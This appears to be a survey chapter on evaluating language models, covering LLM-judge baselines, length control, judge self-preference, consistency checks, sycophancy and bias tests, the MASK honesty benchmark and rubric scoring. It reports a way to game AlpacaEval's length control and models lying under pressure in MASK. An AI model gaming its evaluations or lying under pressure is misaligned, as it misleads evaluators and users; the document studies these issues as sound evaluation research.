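The adjustment removed most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain from extra detail, but Claude 2.1 still gained five points. GPT-4 wrote shorter responses than the baseline, and its win rate rose from 23.6% to 38.1%. Several open models with long responses fell eight places on the leaderboard. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the increase fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

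Dubois and colleagues also looked for ways to cheat. A developer could cut most responses down to a few characters and leave only the best ones intact. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. This raised one score from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length effects reduced the gain, but the score still reached 12.2%.

A more basic objection is that a longer response is sometimes better because it includes more useful detail. A patient who asks about a drug's side effects may need to know all eight. The regression doesn't separate useful detail from padding, so it removes some of the credit for both. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes users want to compare the models at equal length. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot leaderboard but less so for a test of medical advice.

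### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Xu, Ruis and colleagues measured how much AlpacaEval's ranking depends on its baseline. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare every pair among 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, in both orders and twice per order. This gave them 20 rankings, one with each model as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20. On average, 61% of the models kept their rank between any two rankings. These figures don't show how far the other models moved, so many may have moved only one place.

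One possible cause is the judge's inconsistent preferences on single prompts, described earlier. Most of these involved ties rather than clear cycles. The researchers treated any preference close to 50% as a tie, so they also counted cases as inconsistent when A beat B but both tied with C. For three similar models, dropping that rule reduced the number of inconsistent prompts from 68 to 23.

The order of the responses seems to be the main cause of the inconsistency. In 67 of the 68 inconsistent prompts, swapping the two responses changed at least one of the judge's preferences. Xu, Ruis and colleagues argue that the judge's reasoning is also inconsistent in itself, but only one prompt supports this for this trio. Asking the judge to reason before deciding made it less sensitive to order, but the number of inconsistent prompts rose from 68 to 153.

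Even averaged over all the prompts, the win rates weren't fully consistent. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Discrepancies of this size can easily change the ranking of models with similar scores.

#### What a full tournament adds

A round-robin tournament compares each model's output with every other model's. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the results into a ranking without using a baseline model. Xu, Ruis and colleagues compared both this ranking and AlpacaEval's with Chatbot Arena's.

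| Method | Kendall's tau, raw | Kendall's tau, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 0.632 | 0.821 |
| Round robin | 0.684 | 0.863 |

With length control, the tournament put 177 of the 190 pairs of models in the same order as the Arena, compared with 173 for the single baseline. Four more pairs is a small gain for ten times as many comparisons. Length control made a much bigger difference, but the test favoured it because the researchers used a version of the Arena's ranking that also adjusts for style.

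They also devised a tournament that needs fewer matches. A new model first plays a randomly chosen opponent, and the program estimates its strength from the result. In each later match, it plays the model closest to it in estimated strength, and the program updates the estimate. In a field of 20, this takes five opponents instead of 20. The rankings agreed with the Arena's almost exactly as well as the full tournament's did, at least without length control.

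### Small gaps between models

A benchmark can rank models well overall and still be almost useless for comparing two similar ones. It is easy to tell GPT-4o from a small model released two years earlier, but a developer usually wants to know whether a new training method has improved a model slightly. According to *The Progress Illusion*, papers on such methods typically report gains of about two points on AlpacaEval.

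The researchers therefore recalculated Kendall's tau using only pairs of models whose benchmark scores were close. Chatbot Arena again supplied the human ranking.

| Benchmark | All pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 5 | Less than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |

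A tau of 0.196 means that the benchmark and the voters rank about 60% of the pairs in the same order, when coin tosses would give 50%. A two-point gain is therefore very weak evidence that people would prefer the new model. This doesn't show that AlpacaEval is badly designed, because some decline in agreement is inevitable. Models with nearly equal scores may really be nearly equal, and the human ranking of such pairs is uncertain too.

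To see whether another baseline would help, the researchers tested 46 models against each of 20 baselines, again with AlpacaEval's prompts and judge. They sorted the baselines into four groups by Arena score. Average agreement over all pairs ranged from 0.705 for the weakest group to 0.752 for the second strongest. For models less than two points apart, no group averaged more than 0.14, so changing the baseline evidently doesn't make small gaps trustworthy.

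Individual baselines differed more than the groups did. The best was Yi-34B-Chat, from the second group, at 0.795, and the worst was ChatGLM2-6B, a very weak model, at 0.673.

#### The same test with human votes

A fixed baseline can distort rankings even when people do the judging. One study took about 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and kept only those that involved one chosen model, as if it had been the baseline. It repeated this for each of the ten models with the most votes. The resulting rankings had correlations of only 0.40 to 0.58 with the Arena's own ranking.

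Part of this must be noise, since each ranking used only a fraction of the votes. But the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline that AlpacaEval uses, did worst, and noise can't easily explain that because this baseline had more votes than any of the other nine. It was also the best of the ten at ranking models in the top quarter, the quarter it belonged to. In general, baselines were better at ranking models near their own level.

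This pattern was less clear with AlpacaEval's judge. Within each quarter of the tested models, the weakest baselines gave the smallest errors, but there were only three of them. The researchers found no clear rule for choosing a baseline in their data.

### Mid-ranked baselines

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) did find a rule for choosing the baseline, in a larger experiment with 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. Five judges each compared every pair of models on every prompt, giving 866,250 verdicts. For each judge, the researchers built one ranking from all the pairs and 22 more that each used a single model as the baseline. They then measured how well each single-baseline ranking matched the all-pairs ranking and the Arena's own ranking.

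The strongest model, OpenAI's o3, was the worst baseline for all five judges, whichever ranking the researchers used as the standard. The table gives Kendall's tau.

| Judge | All-pairs ranking: best baseline | Average | o3 | Arena ranking: best baseline | Average | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
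| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model from Google. The ranking based on comparisons with Gemma reversed 5 of the 231 pairs in the all-pairs ranking, while the one based on comparisons with o3 reversed 21. Baseline quality plotted against model rank forms an upside-down U, with the strongest and weakest models making the worst baselines.

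The curve is less regular at the weak end than at the strong end. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Llama 4 Maverick ranked as a weak model and was the second-worst baseline, at 0.83. With GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, Llama 4 Maverick was an above-average baseline at 0.92, while o4-mini reached only 0.77. It is therefore safer to avoid the strongest model as a baseline than to rely on choosing a mid-ranked one.

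The researchers repeated the test with 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best baselines, both at 0.96, and the weak Falcon 40B was the worst, at 0.60. The second worst, at 0.78, was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the one AlpacaEval uses.

Arena-Hard uses a better baseline for difficult queries, o3-mini, which scored between 0.85 and 0.97 depending on the judge. But whether a model is mid-ranked depends on the other models in the test. o3 already scores 86.8 against o3-mini on those queries, so o3-mini would also be an extreme baseline for ranking models better than o3.

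#### Why extreme baselines waste comparisons

Suppose we could measure the quality of responses from 0 to 10. Models A and B answer five prompts, and A's response is better on four of them. Three possible baselines write responses of constant quality, the strong one at 9, the middling one at 6 and the weak one at 2.

| Prompt | A's quality | B's quality | Against strong (9) | Against middling (6) | Against weak (2) |
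|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | both lose | A wins, B loses | both win |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | both lose | A wins, B loses | both win |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | both lose | A loses, B wins | both win |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | both lose | A wins, B loses | both win |
| 5 | 8 | 7 | both lose | both win | both win |

Models A and B both win 0% of the time against the strong baseline and 100% against the weak one, so neither baseline can separate them. Against the middling baseline, A wins 80% and B wins 40%. The fifth prompt still doesn't help separate them, because both models beat the baseline on it and the judge never compares them with each other.

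Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for a pair of models if the judge gives the two models different verdicts against the baseline. Averaged over all pairs, 61% of prompts were informative with o3-mini as the baseline but only about 45% with o3, which beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts. Some of those 500 were still informative because the judge could rate one model's loss as clear and the other's as narrow, a difference that a plain win rate discards.

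Real leaderboards have the same problem at the bottom. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports Arena-Hard 2.0 scores between 0.6 and 12.0 for 12 fairly weak models. Three of these models score exactly 4.9, although their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, range from 34.7 to 42.6.

#### How many prompts a benchmark needs

A benchmark needs more prompts when some are wasted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many are needed for a sign test, which compares the number of prompts on which A got a better verdict than B with the number on which B did better, and ignores ties. They allowed a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and required an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

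| A's share of the informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3-mini as baseline | Total with o3 as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Each total is the second column divided by the share of informative prompts. For two close models with o3 as the baseline, that is 617 / 0.45, or about 1,372 prompts. Arena-Hard 2.0 has 750 prompts, which is enough for the second and third rows with either baseline but too few for the first row, even with o3-mini. With an average baseline, a test that also uses the size of each win would need about 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for the sign test.

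The gap in the first row is not especially small when expressed in win rates. If 45% of prompts are informative and A does better on 55% of those, A is ahead on about 25% of all prompts and behind on about 20%, so its win rate would be at most about 4.5 points higher than B's. Detecting the two-point gains that papers report on AlpacaEval would usually take far more than the benchmark's 805 prompts.

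### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may favour responses from its own model or from others by the same company. When every model is compared with the same baseline, this bias can distort the ranking. Suppose the judge and the baseline come from one company, and the judge gives that company's models six extra wins in every hundred comparisons with outside models. An outside model as good as the baseline will score 44%. An equally good model from the same company will score 50%, because the bias doesn't affect comparisons between the company's own models. The company's model will therefore appear six points better than the outside one.

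Benchmarks commonly use a judge and a baseline from the same model family. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo for both. According to Yorke, Arena-Hard 2.0's official judge is Gemini 2.5, and its baseline for creative writing is another Gemini model.

LMSYS compared GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as judges on the original Arena-Hard. With Claude judging, the three Claude 3 models scored between 11 and 17 points higher, but Yi-34B and Starling-7B, which have no connection with Anthropic, gained 23.5 and 22 points. Claude also still ranked a GPT-4 model above itself. The higher scores are therefore not clear evidence of favouritism. LMSYS found that Claude was reluctant to call any response much worse than another, and this leniency would raise the score of every model that usually loses to the baseline.

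A fairer test is whether a judge raises its own score more than it raises other models' scores. Dubois and colleagues published AlpacaEval results from three judges, all using GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. Each row of the table shows the win rates one judge gave four models.

| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
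| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

Mistral Large gave itself 12.8 more points than GPT-4 Turbo did, and gave the other three models an average of 6.9 more. Claude gave itself 2.9 more points than GPT-4 Turbo did, and gave the others 5.6 fewer. This suggests that each has a bias of roughly six to nine points towards itself, if GPT-4 Turbo is neutral between these models. It may not be, since two of them also come from OpenAI.

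All three judges nevertheless ranked the four models in the same order, and both Claude and Mistral Large preferred GPT-4 Turbo's responses to their own. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the bias is real but often smaller than the differences between models. That was true of these four, which are far apart, but a bias of six points could easily reverse the order of two closely matched models. A developer comparing such models should therefore use judges from several companies, preferably including one whose models are not being compared.

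### Is a fixed baseline good enough?

Using a fixed baseline requires fewer comparisons and keeps scores stable. Ranking 22 models takes about 16,000 comparisons with one baseline and 173,250 with every pair. Adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores, whereas in a tournament it can shift every model's Bradley–Terry score. Dubois and colleagues designed length control to preserve this stability by fitting the regression separately for each model.

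Fixing the baseline doesn't make the verdicts repeatable, however. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare GPT-4.1 mini's saved responses with o3-mini's on Arena-Hard's 500 difficult prompts, using the setting meant to minimise randomness, and then ran the identical test again. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so the changes mostly cancelled out. Even a one-point shift can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Across three identical runs, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models.

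In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, the ranking from a full tournament between all pairs of models agreed with the Arena hardly better than the average single-baseline ranking did, despite needing many more comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.495 for all pairs and 0.480 for the average baseline. With Qwen3 8B as the judge, the average baseline did slightly better. Choosing o3 instead of a typical baseline reduced accuracy far more than a tournament would have increased it.

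The evidence on using several baselines is mixed. WildBench's average over three baselines agreed with the Arena on 8 of the 11 pairs of models that its scores put less than two points apart, while no single baseline did better than chance on close pairs. Eleven pairs is a very small sample, though, and three baselines require three times as many comparisons. *The Progress Illusion* reports a test that kept the number of comparisons equal by choosing one baseline at random for each prompt, and this mixing brought no consistent improvement on AlpacaEval.

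A mid-ranked baseline is no more expensive to use than a strong one, so it is the obvious choice for a large leaderboard. Developers can find a suitable model with a small trial. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated the share of informative prompts from ten prompts and at least three models, and the results correlated strongly with those from the full benchmark (0.86 or more). The trial also reliably identified the strongest and weakest models as poor baselines.

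Many developers don't need a leaderboard. A developer who changes how a model is trained can compare the new version directly with the old one, so that every prompt on which the judge prefers one version to the other is informative. Comparing three models with each other takes three sets of verdicts, the same number as comparing each with an outside baseline.

The hardest problem for a long-running leaderboard is that its baseline gradually becomes too weak, and replacing it makes old and new scores incomparable. If the maintainers save every tested model's responses, they can solve this by judging those responses again against the new baseline. At AlpacaEval's prices, rejudging a hundred models would cost less than $1,000.

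## Using the tested model's own outputs as the reference

An evaluator can compare two outputs of the same model instead of comparing its output with another model's. Even when nobody knows the answer to a question, such as who will win an election in 2035, or people disagree about it, as they do about abortion, the evaluator can often state how the model's answers to two related prompts should relate to each other and check whether they do.

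### Testing programs without an answer key

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. To test a program, they need a way to decide whether its output is correct, called a test oracle. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, pointed out that many programs have no practical oracle, often because people wrote them to find answers they didn't have. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour.

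Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, checks how a program's outputs relate to each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. Suppose a program calculates sines and returns 0.5736 for 35°. A tester who can't verify that number may still know that an angle and 180° minus that angle have the same sine, so the program should also return 0.5736 for 145°. If it doesn't, at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

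Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as a rule that if the inputs are related in a certain way, such as one being a paraphrase of the other, then the outputs should also be related in a certain way. They collected 191 such rules from earlier papers. Most require equivalent outputs, but some require different ones, for example when a negation is added.

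The violation rate is the share of prompt pairs whose outputs break the stated relation:

violation rate = pairs that break the relation / pairs tested

Some relations link three or more prompts, and the rate then counts groups instead of pairs. Cho and colleagues applied 36 of their relations to three models in about 560,000 tests and found an average violation rate of 18%.

### Forecasts that should fit together

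Forecasting suits this method because nobody can grade a forecast until the outcome is known. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup, then to be consistent it must give them at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whatever the true chances are. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested two OpenAI models on 1,220 versions of 380 forecasting questions. They asked each question several times, took the median forecast and measured the strength of each consistency violation from 0 to 1. For a question and its negation, the strength is the gap between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. The table shows how often violation strength exceeded 0.2.

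| Check | What should hold | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Four wordings get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A forecast world record never gets worse in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows aren't comparable with each other because the checks measure violations differently. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation. For a question and its negation, the two probabilities should add up to 1, and the total has to differ from 1 by more than 0.2. Comparing the columns is safer, and GPT-4 did better on every check.

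The same method works for decisions that people might dispute even in hindsight. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with better or worse criminal records. An extra crime shouldn't help a suspect get bail, so we can spot some mistakes without knowing who deserves it. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail with the original record but not with a worse one.

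Later studies measured inconsistencies across different checks in a common unit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured each inconsistency by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A model failed a check if its inconsistency was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks on questions from prediction markets.

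Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied a similar measure to 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens.) They asked for the probability that a stock's return on the next day would fall within various ranges, and sent each question in a separate session. One set of answers included these three:

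| Next day's return, in standard deviations | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 40.00% |
| From 0 to 1 | 38.33% |
| From −1 to 1 | 81.67% |

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 78.33%. Someone who divides a dollar equally between bets for the two narrow ranges and a bet against the wide one will make about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2.

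When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions about a stock at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Users rarely ask questions that way, so testing in separate sessions is more realistic. It is also more demanding, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats consistency within a single chat as the weaker requirement. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found a less serious problem, reporting that most models already deal reliably with outcomes that exclude or include one another.

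### Answers that shouldn't depend on the user's side

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To test for it, an evaluator asks the same question twice and changes only the opinion the user expresses. For example, one version of a request to assess a business plan might add "I think it's brilliant." The tone of the reply may change, but the assessment shouldn't. The added words must be irrelevant to the right answer, which isn't always easy to ensure. If the user says she has already found three customers, for instance, the model has a reason to be more optimistic.

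Andrews and Sarkar added short personal notes to their questions about stocks. GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency increased the most when the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, and when the user felt "really optimistic". The 70% guess probably pulled every answer towards that number, including the answers about an event and its opposite, which can't both be that probable. But a note that the user's phone battery was at 70% also made the forecasts less consistent, so some of the effect may come from the number and not from the model's tendency to agree with the user.

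Paired prompts can also test for political bias. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, released in November 2025, contains 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and the other for an essay against them. The two essays should differ in content, so the relation to check is whether the model helps both sides equally well. If one user gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points with a warning, the pair fails.

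Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to the news story *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*. The method compares two responses from the same model, so it needs no reference essay, but it still needs a grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. The two graders differed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed even though one response, while polite and neutral, hadn't done what the user asked.

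A model could pass by refusing both requests, which is why Anthropic reports refusals separately. It could also write equally good essays for both sides and still favour one whenever someone asks for its own view. Equal treatment can also be misleading, as it would be if a model argued just as forcefully for the claim that vaccines cause autism as against it. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

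A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) described a test with 100 topics and five prompts per topic, each written from a different political angle. OpenAI's grader scored each response separately for faults such as dismissing the user's view or inflaming it. According to AINews' *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5*, each prompt also had a reference response that illustrated neutrality. The test therefore uses outside references, but comparing results across the five versions still shows whether a model's behaviour depends on the slant of the question. OpenAI found little bias on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones.

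### What a model believes and what it says

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a test for lying has to establish what a model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it has no reason to lie. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, most of which work as follows:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. It might ask for a press statement that would sound better with a different figure.
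2. The researchers ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure. If the fact is a matter of yes or no, they add two indirect questions.
3. A judge reads each reply and extracts what it says about the fact. If the unpressured answers conflict, or the model doesn't know, the example counts as "no belief".
4. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief. A contradiction counts as a lie, but an evasive reply doesn't.

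The models lied on between 27% of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2). Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but were not more honest (rank correlation −0.60).

To check the results, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o had responded to the pressure prompts, they also asked it whether it had been truthful. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

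Newer models still vary widely in honesty. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of around 45% for most of the models it covers and 88.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also used the MASK procedure and concluded that larger models and better reasoners are not necessarily more honest.

It is less clear how far the scores apply outside the benchmark. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won a game as the impostor, who must deceive the other players. It found no significant relationship, but 12 models are too few to rule one out, and winning depends on skill at deception as well as willingness to deceive.

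Individual verdicts can also be wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports low agreement between MASK's labels and those of a judge that read the whole conversation. The judge often found lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest. MASK checks one chosen fact per example, and a response can be truthful about that fact but misleading about something else. Such errors matter less when comparing models than when deciding whether a particular response is a lie.

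### Comparing models that have different references

One of the facts in MASK is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It was 11.4%. Four models could respond in four ways:

| Model | Without pressure | Under pressure | Accurate belief | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | No |
| B | Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| C | Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | No |
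| D | Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | Yes |

The honest answer is "above 5%" for A and B, and "not above 5%" for C and D. A single answer key would mark C as dishonest when it is only mistaken, and would mark D as honest even though it contradicts itself.

The scores are still comparable because every model gets the same prompts and is judged by the same rule for what counts as a violation. Similarly, we can compare two people by the share of their promises they keep, even if they promised different things.

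However, the comparison is fair only if each model has about the same number of chances to break the rule. Suppose two models lie on half of the examples where they hold a belief. If one has beliefs on 90% of all examples and the other on 60%, they will lie on 45% and 30% of all examples, and the less knowledgeable model will look more honest. A reader of the forum post *The MASK Benchmark* raised a related objection to the honesty score, which is 100% minus the share of lies and therefore gives full credit for evasion and for having no belief. The reply points to an appendix that leaves out the examples without a belief but keeps the evasive ones. With alternative scores, the correlation between size and honesty was weaker but still negative, so the researchers are confident only that honesty doesn't improve with scale.

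A benchmark should therefore report how many examples could have produced a violation, along with the violation rate.

### Consistent but wrong, inconsistent but fine

A language model can pass this kind of test with wrong answers, just as a program that returns zero for every angle passes the sine test. Cho and colleagues used data with known answers, so they could count how often this happened. The model's first answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and in nearly three quarters of those the two answers still satisfied the relation. In 11% of all tests, the first answer was right but the relation failed, which usually points to an error in the second answer that checking only the first would have missed.

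A forecaster that gives every event a 50% probability will pass the checks for negation and paraphrase. It will fail the conditional check, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B), because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be one reason why some checks are better indicators of accuracy than others. Paleka and colleagues compared violations with Brier scores, for which lower is better. On questions from prediction markets, the correlation was 0.92 for the conditional check and 0.60 for negation. On questions generated from news articles, it was 0.71 and −0.36. Andrews and Sarkar also found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

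These correlations come from models that nobody had trained to pass the tests, and they could disappear if developers started doing so. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one check, it did better on that check, but neither its accuracy nor its results on other checks reliably improved. Making forecasts more consistent can also make them more accurate, but doesn't guarantee it. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of making GPT-5.1's forecasts consistent. Using a language model without special training to revise the forecasts removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method, which trains a model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts before revising them, removed more than 80% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9%.

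The opposite mistake is to treat every violation as an error. If two forecasts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but two different answers to an open-ended prompt, such as a request for a metaphor about time, may both be good. For such prompts, the relation should concern something all good answers share, such as a safety warning, or something that shouldn't vary, such as the amount of help each side gets.

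Even for tasks with definite answers, people can misjudge which outputs should match. Cho and colleagues inspected 937 apparent violations by hand, and only about 60% were real faults. In some of the others, a program had changed the meaning of a text it was only supposed to reword.

### Separating violations from sampling noise

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This variety can help when someone wants ideas, but it looks like inconsistency when a test compares the model's answers with each other. Suppose a model answers yes 80% of the time to both a question and a reworded version, so the rewording has no effect. The model will still say yes and then no in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of pairs, and no and then yes in another 16%, so the two answers will contradict each other in 32% of pairs.

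The remedy is a same-prompt control, in which the evaluator asks the original question twice and counts contradictions in the same way. If the control also has a 32% contradiction rate, there is no evidence that the rewording made a difference.

The control should cover both versions of the question. Suppose the rewording raises the share of yes answers from 80% to 100%. Now only 20% of pairs disagree, which is less than the 32% from repeating the original, even though the rewording has a real effect. The reworded question never contradicts itself, so the average of the two controls is 16%, and the violation rate is four points above it. If p and q are the shares of yes answers to the two versions, then

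violation rate − average of the two controls = (p − q)²

Here the increase is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. A 20-point shift in the model's answers adds only four points to the violation rate, so it is usually better to ask each version many times and compare p with q directly. This takes a fair number of samples. If both true shares are 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points with 20 samples of each version and about 6 with 100.

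How much of the inconsistency comes from noise depends on the model and the task. Fluri and colleagues repeated their paraphrase test with four copies of the same question instead of four wordings, and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. In the stock forecasts, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across five attempts, so averaging them helped only a little. Noise seems to matter more for the GPT-5.1 forecasts that Yuan and colleagues studied, where averaging ten runs removed 42% to 53% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure.

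MASK's three unpressured questions remove many unstable answers, but not all. A model that answers yes 80% of the time will give three matching answers in 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of cases, and the benchmark may then record a firm belief. If the researchers asked the same neutral question a fourth time, the answer would differ from the recorded belief about 21% of the time. Scoring this fourth answer as if it were the statement under pressure would show how much of a model's lie rate is noise.

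## Scoring by a list of criteria

A rubric is a list of separate criteria, usually written for one prompt. A judge or rater decides whether the response meets each criterion. This method makes it possible to grade a single response without a reference answer, whereas checking a model's outputs for contradictions doesn't show whether any one of them is good.

For the user whose colleague keeps taking credit for her work, a rubric could include three criteria: the response recommends a concrete next step, explains what might go wrong with it and avoids inventing motives for the colleague. These criteria describe a good response without specifying the advice, so talking to him, telling the manager and keeping records can all meet them, as can advice that the rubric's author didn't anticipate.

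A rubric therefore describes the acceptable set A(x, c) by the properties of its members. The description is coarse, since 20 yes-or-no criteria can sort responses into at most 2²⁰ (about a million) groups, and every response in a group gets the same score. It can also be wrong, either by requiring something a good response doesn't need or by leaving out something that makes a response bad.

### HealthBench's scoring rule

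The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to the forum post *Introducing HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put the number of criteria at more than 48,000, or about ten per conversation. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a response either meets it or doesn't. The score for one response is

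score = total points of all criteria met / total points of the positive criteria

In one HealthBench conversation, a user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and can hardly breathe, and asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough. A simplified rubric for this, with invented criteria and points, might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met by the response? |
|---|---|---|
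| Tells the user to call an ambulance at once | 7 | Yes |
| Recommends an adrenaline injector if the friend has one | 5 | No |
| Tells the user to watch the friend's breathing | 3 | Yes |
| Suggests giving the friend something to drink | −6 | Yes |

The score is (7 + 3 − 6) / 15, or about 27%. The last criterion describes a fault, so meeting it subtracts 6 points. Without that fault, the response would score 10/15, or 67%. The denominator includes only the positive points, so a response that meets the first three criteria and avoids the fourth gets 100%.

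A response that meets only the fourth criterion scores −40%, and benchmarks differ in how they handle negative scores. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of questions from clinicians, averages all the scores, then raises the average to zero if it is negative. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that raises each negative score to zero before averaging. If a model scores 80% on one prompt and −40% on another, its average is 20% by the first method and 40% by the second, so the second method penalizes harmful answers less.

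#### What a total can hide

Adding up points lets a response make up for a serious omission with several minor strengths. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It scores each model on 406 office tasks, both by the average share of rubric weight earned and by the share of tasks on which the model met every required criterion. GPT-5.6 Terra earned more of the weight than Claude Opus 5.5 (76.1% against 67.5%) but met every requirement on fewer tasks (39.4% against 50.7%). GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on the most tasks (74.4%), but it missed at least one critical requirement on about a fifth of all tasks.

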